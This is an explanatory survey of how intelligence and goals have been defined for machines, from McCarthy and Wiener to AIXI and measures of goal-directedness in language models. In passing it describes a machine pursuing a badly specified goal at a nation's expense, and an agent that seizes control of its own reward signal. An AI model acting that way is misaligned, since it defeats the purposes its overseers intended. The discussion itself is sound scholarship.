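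In *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990), Newell defined intelligence as the degree to which a system approximates one that uses all its knowledge for its goals. Missing a flight because nobody announced a road closure doesn't count against a traveler's intelligence, but hearing the announcement and taking the closed road anyway does, because the traveler failed to use that knowledge. Oddly, a very simple machine can be perfectly intelligent under this definition if it uses all of the little it knows. By McCarthy's definition, the same machine would rank low because it can achieve very little.

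### Purposes that people put into machines

McCarthy, Newell and Simon all described how well a system pursues a goal without asking whether the goal is worth pursuing. The advice taker would plan a burglary instead of a trip to the airport if someone changed the premise that states its goal. Leaving that question out helps a theory of ability, because two people can agree on how capable a machine is while disagreeing about what it should do. It also means that greater intelligence, by these definitions, does not protect against a badly chosen goal.

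Norbert Wiener warned in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that if people use a machine they cannot interrupt effectively, they must be quite sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a machine that learns to plan a war by playing war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points and sacrifice the nation. He thought people might notice the problem too late, because machines act so much faster than people do.

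Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program was one of Wiener's examples, replied in the same journal that a machine has no will and produces only what people have put into it. This does not answer Wiener's objection, because the war-planning machine could cause a disaster without a will if its designers wrote its scoring rule carelessly.

Stuart Russell took up the warning in *Human Compatible* (2019). He described the standard approach to AI as building machines that achieve whatever objectives people give them, and compared its users with King Midas, whose wish that everything he touched turn to gold also applied to his food. Russell proposed that machines instead pursue people's own objectives while remaining uncertain what those are, and treat human behavior as evidence about them. Such a machine would have a reason to let someone switch it off, because the attempt suggests that it has misjudged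 what people want. Russell's proposal changes which goal designers should give a machine, and is compatible with McCarthy's account of what it takes to achieve a goal.

### Adapting with too little knowledge and time

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, thinks such definitions miss what is distinctive about minds. In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as a system's ability to adapt to its surroundings when it lacks the knowledge and resources, chiefly time, to solve its problems perfectly. The system must be finite, work under time pressure, and accept new tasks at any moment, including tasks nobody prepared it for. By "adapt" he means trying to use past experience to deal with the future, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its experience is still adapting even if the world changes and the adjustment fails.

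Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be a constant ability, not a failure to solve problems, so in his view a calculator has no intelligence, however reliably it achieves the goal of multiplying correctly. He objects to defining intelligence as the ability to solve hard problems because nobody has a principled list of the problems that require it. If the list includes every problem, AI covers all of computing, and if it includes only the problems machines cannot yet solve, each success removes one. He calls the early definitions by McCarthy, Minsky, and Newell and Simon "intuitive but vague", and thinks they left the field without an agreed aim.

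Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, treats skill as a score S(t) at time t and intelligence as the rate S′(t) at which that score changes. Suppose one program scores 90 on a test every day, while another rises from 10 to 50 in ten days. The first has more skill, but the second gains 4 points a day and is more intelligent by Wang's standard. He points out that the original intelligence quotient divided a child's mental age by its actual age, so it too was closer to a measure of speed of development than of skill. The rate is easy to misread, however, because a learner already at the top score can no longer improve. Wang also concedes that nearly all schools of AI still test intelligence by whether a system accomplishes tasks.

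*Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in his definition, which would bring it closer to how people use the word "intelligence" for animals and human experts. Rapaport objects that Wang exaggerates the contrast with ordinary programs. He says AI researchers have always used heuristics, which he defines as exact algorithms for finding a good enough answer, so a program can follow fixed rules and still cope with limited resources.

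### Learning new skills efficiently

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then at Google, starts from Legg and Hutter's summary of some 70 definitions, that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He splits this into skill ("achieving goals") and generality ("in a wide range of environments"). He argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can produce it by building in knowledge of the task or by supplying unlimited practice. For example, a program could play a game well by looking up the nearest match in an enormous table of situations, each stored with a good move, without understanding anything outside the table.

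OpenAI's program Five played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Within days of Five's public release, players who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably. Five handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its built-in knowledge, its experience and how far the new tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two players with the same background practice an unfamiliar game for ten hours, and then one wins 70 games in 100 and the other wins 40. The first is more intelligent by this measure. A third player who wins 95 after thousands of years of practice is more skilled than either but may be less intelligent.

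In Chollet's view, a finished chess program contains only the product of its programmers' intelligence, as a sheet of paper may contain a proof. This is close to McCarthy's complaint about chess, but Chollet adds a standard that McCarthy's definition lacked, which is how efficiently a system acquires skills. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's proposal, accepts such efficiency as one sign of intelligence but questions whether it captures the whole intuitive notion. Wang agrees with Chollet that tests should measure learning, but considers his test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, too specific to vision.

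Chollet's account still includes goals. In his formal model, a task includes a function that scores each response, and the system's implicit goal is to produce programs that score well. He says he does "not attempt to model why" the system should pursue this goal. His definition changes what a test should measure, but it takes the goal as given, as McCarthy's does.

### A profile of human abilities

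In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To make this measurable, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of results on how people's scores on different tests vary together. The theory places general intelligence above a set of broad abilities, each containing narrower ones. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers had debated general intelligence largely without using this literature, which already defined it.

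The score gives equal weight to ten abilities, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, working memory and speed. Achieving goals appears only in "planning", one of five parts of reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than "its actuators or sensors". *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) counts six physical or sensory abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues excluded from the psychologists' longer list. The exclusion resembles McCarthy's restriction of intelligence to the "computational part".

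McCarthy would probably have objected to the tests. He thought that making computers score well on IQ tests would do little to make them useful. A child's ability to repeat a long row of digits correlates with other abilities, but even a very limited computer can do the task easily. Hendrycks and colleagues include recall of short digit sequences among their working-memory tests. They reply in part that compensating for a missing ability is harder on a broad set of basic tests than on a few general tasks. A broad set does help to find gaps, but it doesn't show that the abilities depend on one another in machines as they do in people, and the theory rests on evidence from people.

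GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 percent. GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories. An average can hide such a gap. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) therefore requires sufficient ability in every area and varies an exponent p in the way the scores are combined. If s₁ to s₁₀ are the ten scores as fractions, the generalized mean is

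M = [(s₁ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ)/10]^(1/p).

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average. Smaller values of p penalize weak areas more heavily, and as p approaches 0 a single zero brings the total to zero.

| Exponent p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 57% |
| 0.5 | 15% | 49% |
| Approaching 0 | 0% | 0% |

Choosing p means judging how far strength in one area can make up for weakness in another. A person with severe amnesia may still reason well, which is a reason not to let a zero in one area determine the overall score.

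These definitions also differ on whether intelligence should be measured by human standards. Chollet thinks a human frame of reference is necessary, because any measure needs a range of tasks and human tasks are the only range that people can assess meaningfully. Wang considers it pointless to test a robot on human problems if its sensors are very different from human senses. In a 1988 passage that Wang quotes, McCarthy wrote that the methods for achieving goals are similar "whether the problem solver is human, a Martian, or a computer program".

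A high ability score also doesn't show what a system will do without instructions. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the ability-profile definition excludes autonomous agency and does not state whether succeeding when prompted is enough. A system that answers an examiner's questions and does nothing otherwise could in principle score 100 percent.

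## How to tell whether a system has a goal

Anyone who applies McCarthy's definition of intelligence must first decide which systems have goals. In 1943 Rosenblueth and colleagues left that decision to the observer, calling behavior purposeful if it "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal. Several philosophers later looked for a definition that did not depend on an observer, but Daniel Dennett included the observer in his.

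### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to predict its next move. A player who takes the *physical stance* predicts the move from the machine's exact physical state and the laws of nature. In principle the player could trace every current until the computer printed its move, but there are far too many variables to do this in practice. The physical stance is useful mainly for breakdowns, as when someone predicts that a computer will not answer because it is unplugged.

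From the *design stance*, the player would predict the computer's moves from its program, assuming that every part works. The prediction fails if a part breaks. Dennett thought that the best chess programs had already become too complex for even their designers to predict this way.

A chess player who takes the *intentional stance* toward a computer opponent treats it as having goals, such as checkmate, and information, such as the positions of the pieces. The player works out the most rational move and expects the computer to make it. This prediction fails if a weakness in the program makes it choose a worse move, but it often succeeds when no other method is practical. Dennett calls anything that people can predict this way an *intentional system*.

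Dennett's definition does not require the computer to "really" have beliefs and desires. Someone who prefers to speak of stored information and goal specifications will make the same calculation and reach the same prediction. The choice of stance is practical, and one person can change stances with the task. An opponent would use the intentional stance, since a player who refuses to, Dennett remarked, must accept being checkmated. Someone redesigning the program would use the design stance, and someone repairing the computer would use the physical stance.

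Beliefs and desires are hard to identify separately. A mouse that sees a cat at one hole and cheese at another will go to the cheese, if it wants to eat and to avoid the cat. But an observer infers what the mouse seems to know and want partly from each other. Dennett accepted that this reasoning is circular, but he thought natural selection provides a starting point for living things, because animals must mostly want what helps them survive and reproduce. A machine has no such evolutionary history, so an observer has to rely on its behavior and whatever is known about its design.

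### The thermostat's owner and its repairer

Richard Sutton used Dennett's idea to complete McCarthy's definition. His short note *The Definition of Intelligence* (2016) proposes that a system achieves goals if it is "more usefully understood" by what it brings about than by how it works inside. His 2020 commentary, *John McCarthy's definition of intelligence*, makes the same addition.

His main example is a thermostat. A resident predicts it best by its outcome, a steady temperature, so for the resident it has a goal. A repairer has to know which part closes which circuit, so for the repairer it has no goal. Similarly, a weak player does best to treat a chess program as trying to checkmate them. The person who wrote the program may predict it better from its code, at least if the program does not look many moves ahead.

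On this account, a machine can lose its goal without changing. As a programmer comes to understand a chess program better, the program may stop being a goal-achieving system for that programmer, and so stop being intelligent, even though it wins as many games as before. Sutton accepts that having a goal depends on the relationship between the system and an observer, not on the system alone.

Whether a system has a goal can depend on the observer and still be a matter of fact. Similarly, whether a lock is secure depends on the burglar's tools, but not on anyone's opinion. Once someone specifies what an observer knows and how much time they have, anyone can check which method of prediction works better. A game-playing program's share of wins does not depend on the observer, although the description of those wins as achieving a goal does.

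This reply is less convincing for an observer who could calculate everything from physics. For that observer, even people might have no goals, and so no intelligence. A defender of Sutton can answer that this observer would have to redo the calculation for every differently built chess program, whereas "it is trying to checkmate me" describes all of them. The goal is then useful even to this observer, but only if "usefully understood" means more than predicting the next move.

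### Goals that come from learning

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, looks for goals in a system's history instead of in its relation to an observer. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory of action. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets because they taste good. Seeing a red pellet puts the bird's visual system in a certain state, and learning connects that state to pecking because the state correlates with the presence of red pellets. For Dretske, this learning makes the pecking an action. A thermostat's internal state also correlates with the temperature, but a manufacturer connected that state to the furnace, so the thermostat does not act in this sense.

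Butlin thinks this criterion is too broad. AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, also learned to connect internal states with outputs. But in his view it pursues no goal, because labeling one picture doesn't affect which picture comes next. He therefore adds the condition that the system must have learned to produce outputs because they help it do well later. A network trained by reinforcement learning to play Atari games meets this condition because it can learn a move that scores nothing but leads to a position where it can score. The 1983 pole-balancer would qualify for the same reason.

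Butlin's account gives a single answer for the resident and the repairer, but observers cannot apply it just by watching what a system does. A hand-written program could make exactly the same game moves as the trained network, but only the network would have learned its moves because of their effects. Dennett had also asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. Butlin follows Dretske on this point without fully defending it.

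### Ten right choices in a maze

Suppose a hungry rat runs a maze with two arms. Before each run, an experimenter tosses a coin to decide which arm will hold food, and the rat enters the baited arm ten times out of ten. If it chose at random, the probability of this result would be

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001.

If it was seeking the food and chose correctly 90 percent of the time, the probability would be

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

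The result is about 357 times as likely for the goal-seeker, so chance is a poor explanation.

But the rat may simply follow the rule "turn toward the stronger smell". If it follows this rule 90 percent of the time, the probability of ten right choices is again 0.35. More runs of the same kind would not distinguish the two explanations, because both predict the same choices. This is the old problem of several goals fitting one behavior, except that one candidate is now a rule with no goal in it.

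The experimenter has to test the rat where the two explanations predict different behavior. The experimenter could let the rat watch food go into an airtight box in the left arm, then rub food scent on the right arm. Assuming 90 percent reliability, a food-seeker that remembers what it saw goes left nine times in ten, and a smell-follower goes left one time in ten. Three left turns in a row would favor the food-seeking explanation by 9³, or 729, to 1.

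If the rat goes right instead, an observer can still attribute the goal to it by assuming a different belief. Perhaps the rat thinks that food is wherever the smell is. Dennett observed that people reason about one another in the same way. When a prediction fails, they first suppose that the other person did not hear, did not know or wanted something else, and only later question whether the person is rational. This defense gets weaker with repetition, because a rat that has found the right-hand arm empty twenty times should have stopped expecting food there.

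### Agents and devices

The comparison in the maze is a small version of a general method. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, describe any system in two ways. As a *device*, it follows a rule that connects its inputs to its outputs. As an *agent*, it chooses outputs that serve some goal, with occasional mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that the system is an agent. If the two descriptions start out equally likely, it is

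P(agent | behavior) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed behavior averaged over all the agents under consideration, and D is the same average over all the devices.

Orseau and colleagues tried this in a grid with walls and four colored balloons. Each possible goal was to reach one of the balloons. The possible devices reacted only to the square in front of them and their own last move. There are 24 combinations of these and four moves to choose from, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible fixed rules. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of A and D for several paths, so a lower number means a better explanation.

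| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight path, the difference of 6.85 means odds of about 940 to 1 in favor of an agent. The inefficient path also looks like an agent's, because the balloon is so hard to reach that no simple reaction would lead there. A rule for turning describes the system that turns at walls much better than "wants to avoid walls" does, just as "follow the smell" might describe the rat.

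The result depends on which goals the observer considers. Orseau and colleagues examined a path that led toward one balloon and then turned toward another. The device explanation was better when they assumed a single fixed goal, but the agent explanation was better by a wide margin when they allowed the goal to change on rare occasions.

The experimenters could choose the object's moves themselves, so the object needed no goal of its own. The method uses only the object's path as evidence, regardless of what produced it. This fits Dennett's and Sutton's views, but on Butlin's view it would leave out the evidence that matters.

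When two explanations fit equally well, as in the maze, the one with the higher starting probability remains more likely. One option is to give each description a weight of 2⁻ˡ, where l is its length in bits. If the smell rule takes 10 bits and the goal takes 13, the rule starts with odds of 8 to 1. A thermostat is a borderline case because "start heating below 20 degrees" and "keep the room near 20 degrees" are about equally long. Orseau and colleagues contrast it with a network in AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network picks moves by reacting to the board, without searching ahead, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" takes a few words.

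The length of a description depends on its language and on what the observer may leave out. The agent description of the Go network is short partly because it omits the calculation of which moves would win. One version of the method counts computing time against devices but does not count planning against agents. Orseau and colleagues noticed that everything might then look like an agent, and they suggested compensating by giving goals a lower starting probability. The result still depends on the observer's assumptions, although the calculation makes them explicit.

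### What happens when actions have different effects

In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Zachary Kenton and colleagues proposed a test that changes the consequences of a system's actions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their informal definition of agents as systems that would change how they act if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. In the maze, the experimenter could cross the corridors so that turning left leads to the right arm. A rat that wants the food and has discovered the change will reverse its turns, while a rat with a fixed habit of turning toward the smell will keep ending up in the wrong arm.

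A thermostat does badly on this test. If an installer connects it to an air conditioner by mistake, it will keep cooling a cold room. The installer, not the thermostat, would adapt by changing the wiring after discovering the mistake. Ashby's homeostat does better because it changed its own wiring after he reversed a connection. Whether it passes depends on what the test means by "aware", since its relays detected that a magnet had swung too far but not that the swing had a new cause.

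### A score for goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott et al., 2024) treats having a goal as a matter of degree. Under its definition, quoted in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025), a decision is goal-directed toward some measure of success to the extent that we can predict it well by assuming the system is optimizing that measure. The score is lowest for random choices and highest when there is only one best action and the system always takes it.

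The rat's choices can illustrate the idea. One can count how many bits better the hypothesis predicts each choice than a coin toss does. If the rat chooses the baited arm with probability p, the best prediction of this kind gains

1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per choice. This is 0 for a rat that chooses at random, about 0.53 for one that is right 90 percent of the time, and 1 for one that is always right. The smell-follower gets the same score as the food-seeker, because the measure tells how well a goal predicts the choices and not what produces them.

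Rajcic and Søgaard test the definition on odd cases. In a maze with no cheese, a mouse looking for cheese has no best move, and an observer cannot tell its search from aimless wandering. MacDermott and colleagues had proved that no system can be goal-directed toward something it cannot affect, so every mouse in this maze scores zero. A score of zero is sensible for a stone, but less so for the mouse, which may be searching as hard as a person who looks for matches in an empty drawer. In another case, a black hole swallows the mouse wherever it goes. Whether the mouse can "affect" that outcome depends on how one models the situation.

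A different problem arises when two mice compete for one piece of cheese. The best move for each depends on what the other will do, and a mouse that walks away from the cheese may be bluffing or may have a poor sense of smell. Methods exist for calculating the best moves, but the computation they require grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude from such cases that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system. The score does depend on the model, but two people who agree on a model can still get the same score, and they could also compare several models to check whether their conclusion changes.

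### Do language models have goals?

In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton again quoted McCarthy's definition and denied that large language models meet it. He said that a system without goals is merely behaving. Patel replied that language models do have a goal, which is to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Sutton answered that this was not a "substantive goal", because the predictions do not influence the words that arrive.

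Sutton also argued that a language model has no way to tell during a conversation whether it has said the right thing. It may answer if asked how a user will respond, but it will not learn from being wrong. Patel pointed out that a model working on a math problem may notice that its approach is failing and start over. Sutton disagreed, saying that the next word is the model's own action, not a prediction of what the world will do in response.

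Patel's best example was a model that had performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad and seemed to have the goal of solving the problems. Sutton conceded that in mathematics such systems "can have a goal to find the proof", and said that people in some way give them that goal. But he maintained that mathematics is different from the physical world, where a system has to learn the consequences of its actions from experience.

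His view in the interview is stricter than his 2016 note, which says a system has a goal if it is more useful to understand it in terms of outcomes than mechanisms. Almost no one can predict what a language model will do from its billions of internal numbers, but a user can often predict that it will try to answer the question. By this definition, the model has a goal for that user, just as a thermostat has one for a resident.

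Butlin's account is closer to Sutton's later view. A network that only learns to predict existing text resembles AlexNet, because its predictions do not change the text that comes next in training. When people use the finished network to write, its words become part of its next input, but it did not learn to choose them for their later effects.

When developers use reinforcement learning to reward a language model only for a correct final answer, it learns to write earlier steps because they lead to that answer, which is instrumental behavior by Butlin's standard. Developers also train models on long tasks with tools, in which a model may write a program, run it, read the error message and correct the program. The model's output then affects what it receives next, and the reward makes some outcomes better than others, so Sutton's objections to next-token prediction as a goal don't apply.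 His complaint that the model stops learning after training may still be true, but that doesn't show that it lacks a goal, since he counted a thermostat, which never learns, as achieving one.

A model's training method alone does not show how reliably it pursues a given goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that reasons in text before it answers. The model saw a complete map of a grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The grids were 7 to 15 squares on each side, and some were open while others were mazes.

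The model chose the best move less often in larger grids and in grids with more walls. Arghal and colleagues then rotated the grids, reflected them, or swapped the start with the goal. These changes left the problems equally difficult and made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. A model that had only learned habits such as "go right and down" would have done worse. In another set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did successfully every time.

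The model also sometimes moved toward keys when they were useless. When the door was removed, it still picked up the key in 17 percent of attempts, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were toward the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one passed a useless key, it collected the key in 67 percent of attempts. An observer could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys. It might equally have learned from its training text that keys in mazes are usually needed, in which case it had the right goal but wrongly believed that it needed the key.

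It is hard to tell a strange goal from a false belief by behavior alone. Arghal and colleagues therefore also trained probes to read the model's internal activity, as other researchers had done to find plans inside networks. They recovered a rough map that included the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves broadly agreed with this map. If a move is wrong on the real grid but right on the internal map, the fault is more likely in the map than in the goal. The probes offer some evidence about what a system "believes" that doesn't depend on assuming what it wants.

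Grids are a small test compared with a long task involving tools, in which a model may have to pursue one goal through hundreds of actions without seeing everything relevant. Arghal and colleagues found that even leading language models performed poorly when they could see only part of a grid, and often retraced their steps unnecessarily. A model that does this may be pursuing its goal weakly, or pursuing it strongly but losing track of where it has been.

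Tom Everitt and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in 2025. They first measured what a model could do on the parts of a task, then calculated how well it would do on the whole task if it fully used those abilities. Suppose one model could complete 80 of 100 tasks but completes only 60, while another could complete 50 and does. The second model is more goal-directed, even though it completes fewer tasks. According to Arghal and colleagues, Everitt's group found that goal-directedness in language models is measurably different from performance and carries over from one task to another.

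## Universal intelligence and the step from goals to reward

An experimenter who cannot tell what goal a system has can give it one instead. Legg and Hutter (2007) took this approach in *Universal Intelligence*. They started from the informal idea that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and defined each part mathematically. The resulting formula gives a single score to any agent, whether a person, a fly or a chess program.

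### From a goal to a reward

Legg and Hutter used rewards to teach an agent its goal, much as people train dogs by giving treats for some actions and not others. A goal built in by the designer would limit each agent to that one goal. People explain goals to one another in words, but that doesn't work well even with dogs. At each step, the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is always to collect as much reward as it can, but the environment determines what it has to do to get it.

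Legg and Hutter illustrate this with a game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses whether 0, 1 or 2 heads will come up and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, one head comes up half the time, so the best policy is always to guess 1. If each coin instead lands heads 80 percent of the time, two heads come up in 64 percent of rounds and one head in 32 percent, so the player should guess 2. An agent that counts the heads can learn this without anyone telling it that the coins are biased.

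### The formula

Adding up rewards raises a question about time. Suppose a quick agent finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step, while an exploring agent averages 0.2 for 80 steps and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the explorer leads by 936 to 900. The usual solution is a discount factor. With a factor of 0.95, though, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and some tasks need more. Legg and Hutter wanted a definition without such a setting, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The ability of agent π in environment μ is then its expected total reward:

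V(π, μ) = expected value of r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … ≤ 1

The "wide range of environments" became the set E of all computable environments of this kind, meaning those for which a computer could calculate the probability of each response. A game of coin tosses qualifies because its probabilities are computable, even though its outcomes are unpredictable. Environments outside this set may have no finite description, so no one could program a test that used them.

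There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter gave more weight to simple ones, following Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Intelligence tests reward the same preference. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and gives 58 next.

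They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A trillion zeros have low complexity because a short program can print a zero over and over, whereas a long random string usually has no program much shorter than itself. If K(μ) is the complexity of environment μ, its weight is 2 to the power −K(μ), so each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of an agent is

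Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

For a toy example, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 6 bits.

| Complexity | Weight | Agent A's reward | Agent B's reward | Added to A's score | Added to B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0125 | 0.0563 |
| 6 | 0.0156 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.0031 | 0.0141 |
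| Total | | | | 0.241 | 0.195 |

Agent B does far better in two of the three environments, but Agent A scores higher because the simplest environment has more than three times the combined weight of the other two.

The weights depend on the length of an environment's description, not on how hard it is to do well there. A complex environment can still be easy. For example, every agent succeeds in an environment that responds in very complicated ways but gives the highest possible reward whatever the agent does.

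Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks some simple agents sensibly. IBM's Deep Blue plays chess superbly but fails in almost every other environment, so it scores below a basic program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation. That program scores below one that looks two steps ahead. On a playground slide, for example, resting at the bottom earns a small reward at once, while climbing earns nothing until the agent slides down. With the rewards Legg and Hutter chose, climbing and then sliding earns more than five times as much as resting for two steps, but an agent that considers only the next reward will climb only by accident.

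### AIXI

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI begins with every computable environment as a hypothesis, weighted by simplicity. After each observation, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted the observation well. It then considers every possible sequence of future actions and responses and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

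Even an ideal agent can fail in a particular case. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or No?" A player who answers yes gets the note. By the thirteenth round, yes is the sensible answer, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who gives it. A player too dim to notice the pattern may answer no and survive. The formula therefore scores an agent on its expected results over many environments, where such luck should average out.

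### Where the parts came from

Legg and Hutter present their formula as a step-by-step formalization of what experts mean by intelligence, but they write that the work began with AIXI. Hutter had defined a ranking of agents that puts AIXI at the top, and universal intelligence is derived from that ranking. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that AIXI combines reinforcement learning with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction. In 1964 Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by considering all the programs that could produce it, with more weight on the shorter ones. Hutter extended this from an observer who only predicts to an agent whose actions affect what it sees next.

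Legg and Hutter instead derive the informal definition from features that many existing definitions share. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions, 18 from dictionaries and groups, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The list includes McCarthy's sentence, a passage from Newell and Simon's 1976 lecture, and Legg and Hutter's own definition.

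*Universal Intelligence* gives a narrower account, in which the wording of Legg and Hutter's definition comes from ten definitions of human intelligence, nearly all by individual psychologists. McCarthy's definition appears only later, among several with "clear connections" to theirs. Newell and Simon appear among the researchers who include limits on resources, which Legg and Hutter reject. Neither paper quotes the sentence in Newell and Simon's 1976 lecture about measuring intelligence by the ability to achieve stated ends, which is closer to Legg and Hutter's own view. Legg and Hutter clearly knew McCarthy's definition, and it may have influenced their wording, but the mathematics came from Solomonoff, Hutter and reinforcement learning.

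*Universal Intelligence* cites neither Wiener nor Ashby. Legg and Hutter do note that control theory uses the same framework as theirs under different names, with a controller as the agent and the system it controls as the environment. They took the framework from reinforcement learning, whose founders had built on Klopf's reward-seeking elements.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula does not account for how much computation an agent needs. Newell and Simon, Wang and others had included resource limits in their definitions, but Legg and Hutter considered such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". They argued that if every real machine has limited resources, a definition need not mention them. If a vastly more powerful kind of computer were invented, it would be odd to call its programs unintelligent because they used so much of that power. A rat with human abilities would not be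 more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

These arguments show that ability differs from efficiency, but an engineer still has to choose among programs that can run. The formula ranks AIXI highest, although no computer can run it, and gives a huge table of stored answers the same score as a clever program that behaves identically. Legg and Hutter accept the equal score because they care only about what an agent can do. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that a table storing enough of AIXI's early moves could score arbitrarily close to AIXI, although there is no general method for filling in the table because AIXI is incomputable. Bounded optimality addresses the engineer's problem by seeking the best program for a given machine.

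The measure also leaves out the agent's own goals. A cat that ignores an experimenter's rewards to hunt a mouse would get a low score, even though it may be pursuing its own goal brilliantly. Legg and Hutter recognize that people do not receive rewards from the universe, since the pain of touching something hot arises inside the body. They also recognize that an agent that controlled its own reward could give itself the maximum all the time. They suggest that a more accurate scheme would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system that judges the state of the environment, but for simplicity they make the goal system part of the environment.

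Finally, the formula has no aspiration level, because more reward always raises an agent's score. If a reward of 0.5 is good enough in the toy example, agent B succeeds in all three environments and A in only one. Counting each success as 1, with the same weights as before, B scores 0.328 and A scores 0.25, which reverses their order. An environment can include an aspiration level by giving a reward of 1 when the agent reaches it and 0 otherwise. But the agent still gains by making success more certain, like the agent that keeps counting its cups.

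### A score that nobody can compute

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string, so no program can calculate universal intelligence exactly. Legg and Hutter reply that defining intelligence is different from testing for it. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, although nobody can check for every possible regularity. In practice, mathematicians run many tests, and Legg and Hutter suggest similarly testing agents in a large sample of environments.

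An earlier related test, José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, replaced Kolmogorov complexity with a measure that also counts a program's running time, which makes it computable. People taking the test continue sequences of letters. "a, d, g, j" has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. "a, a, z, c, y, e, x" has a complexity of 12, and the answer is g, because the sequence alternates between a series that moves back one letter at a time and one that moves forward two. People's results were reasonable, but the test measures only prediction, since their answers do not change what comes next.

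The comparison with randomness supports the distinction between a definition and a test, but it doesn't guarantee that a practical test will rank agents correctly. The length of a known program for an environment is only an upper limit on the environment's complexity. If someone finds a shorter program, the environment's weight increases and the ranking may change.

### Which machine measures simplicity

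The length of a program depends on the computer chosen to run it, which Legg and Hutter call the *reference machine*. On a different reference machine, the first environment in the toy example might have a complexity of 4 and the second a complexity of 2. Agent A would then score 0.109 and B 0.270, so B would count as more intelligent, although neither agent had changed.

Changing the reference machine changes the complexity of anything by at most a fixed number of bits, because one general-purpose computer can simulate another. The number of errors made by Solomonoff's method of prediction therefore also changes by at most a constant. This limit protects rankings of agents less well, since a change of only 2 bits in the example multiplied one weight by four and divided another by four. Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent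 agents if the reference machine was simple.

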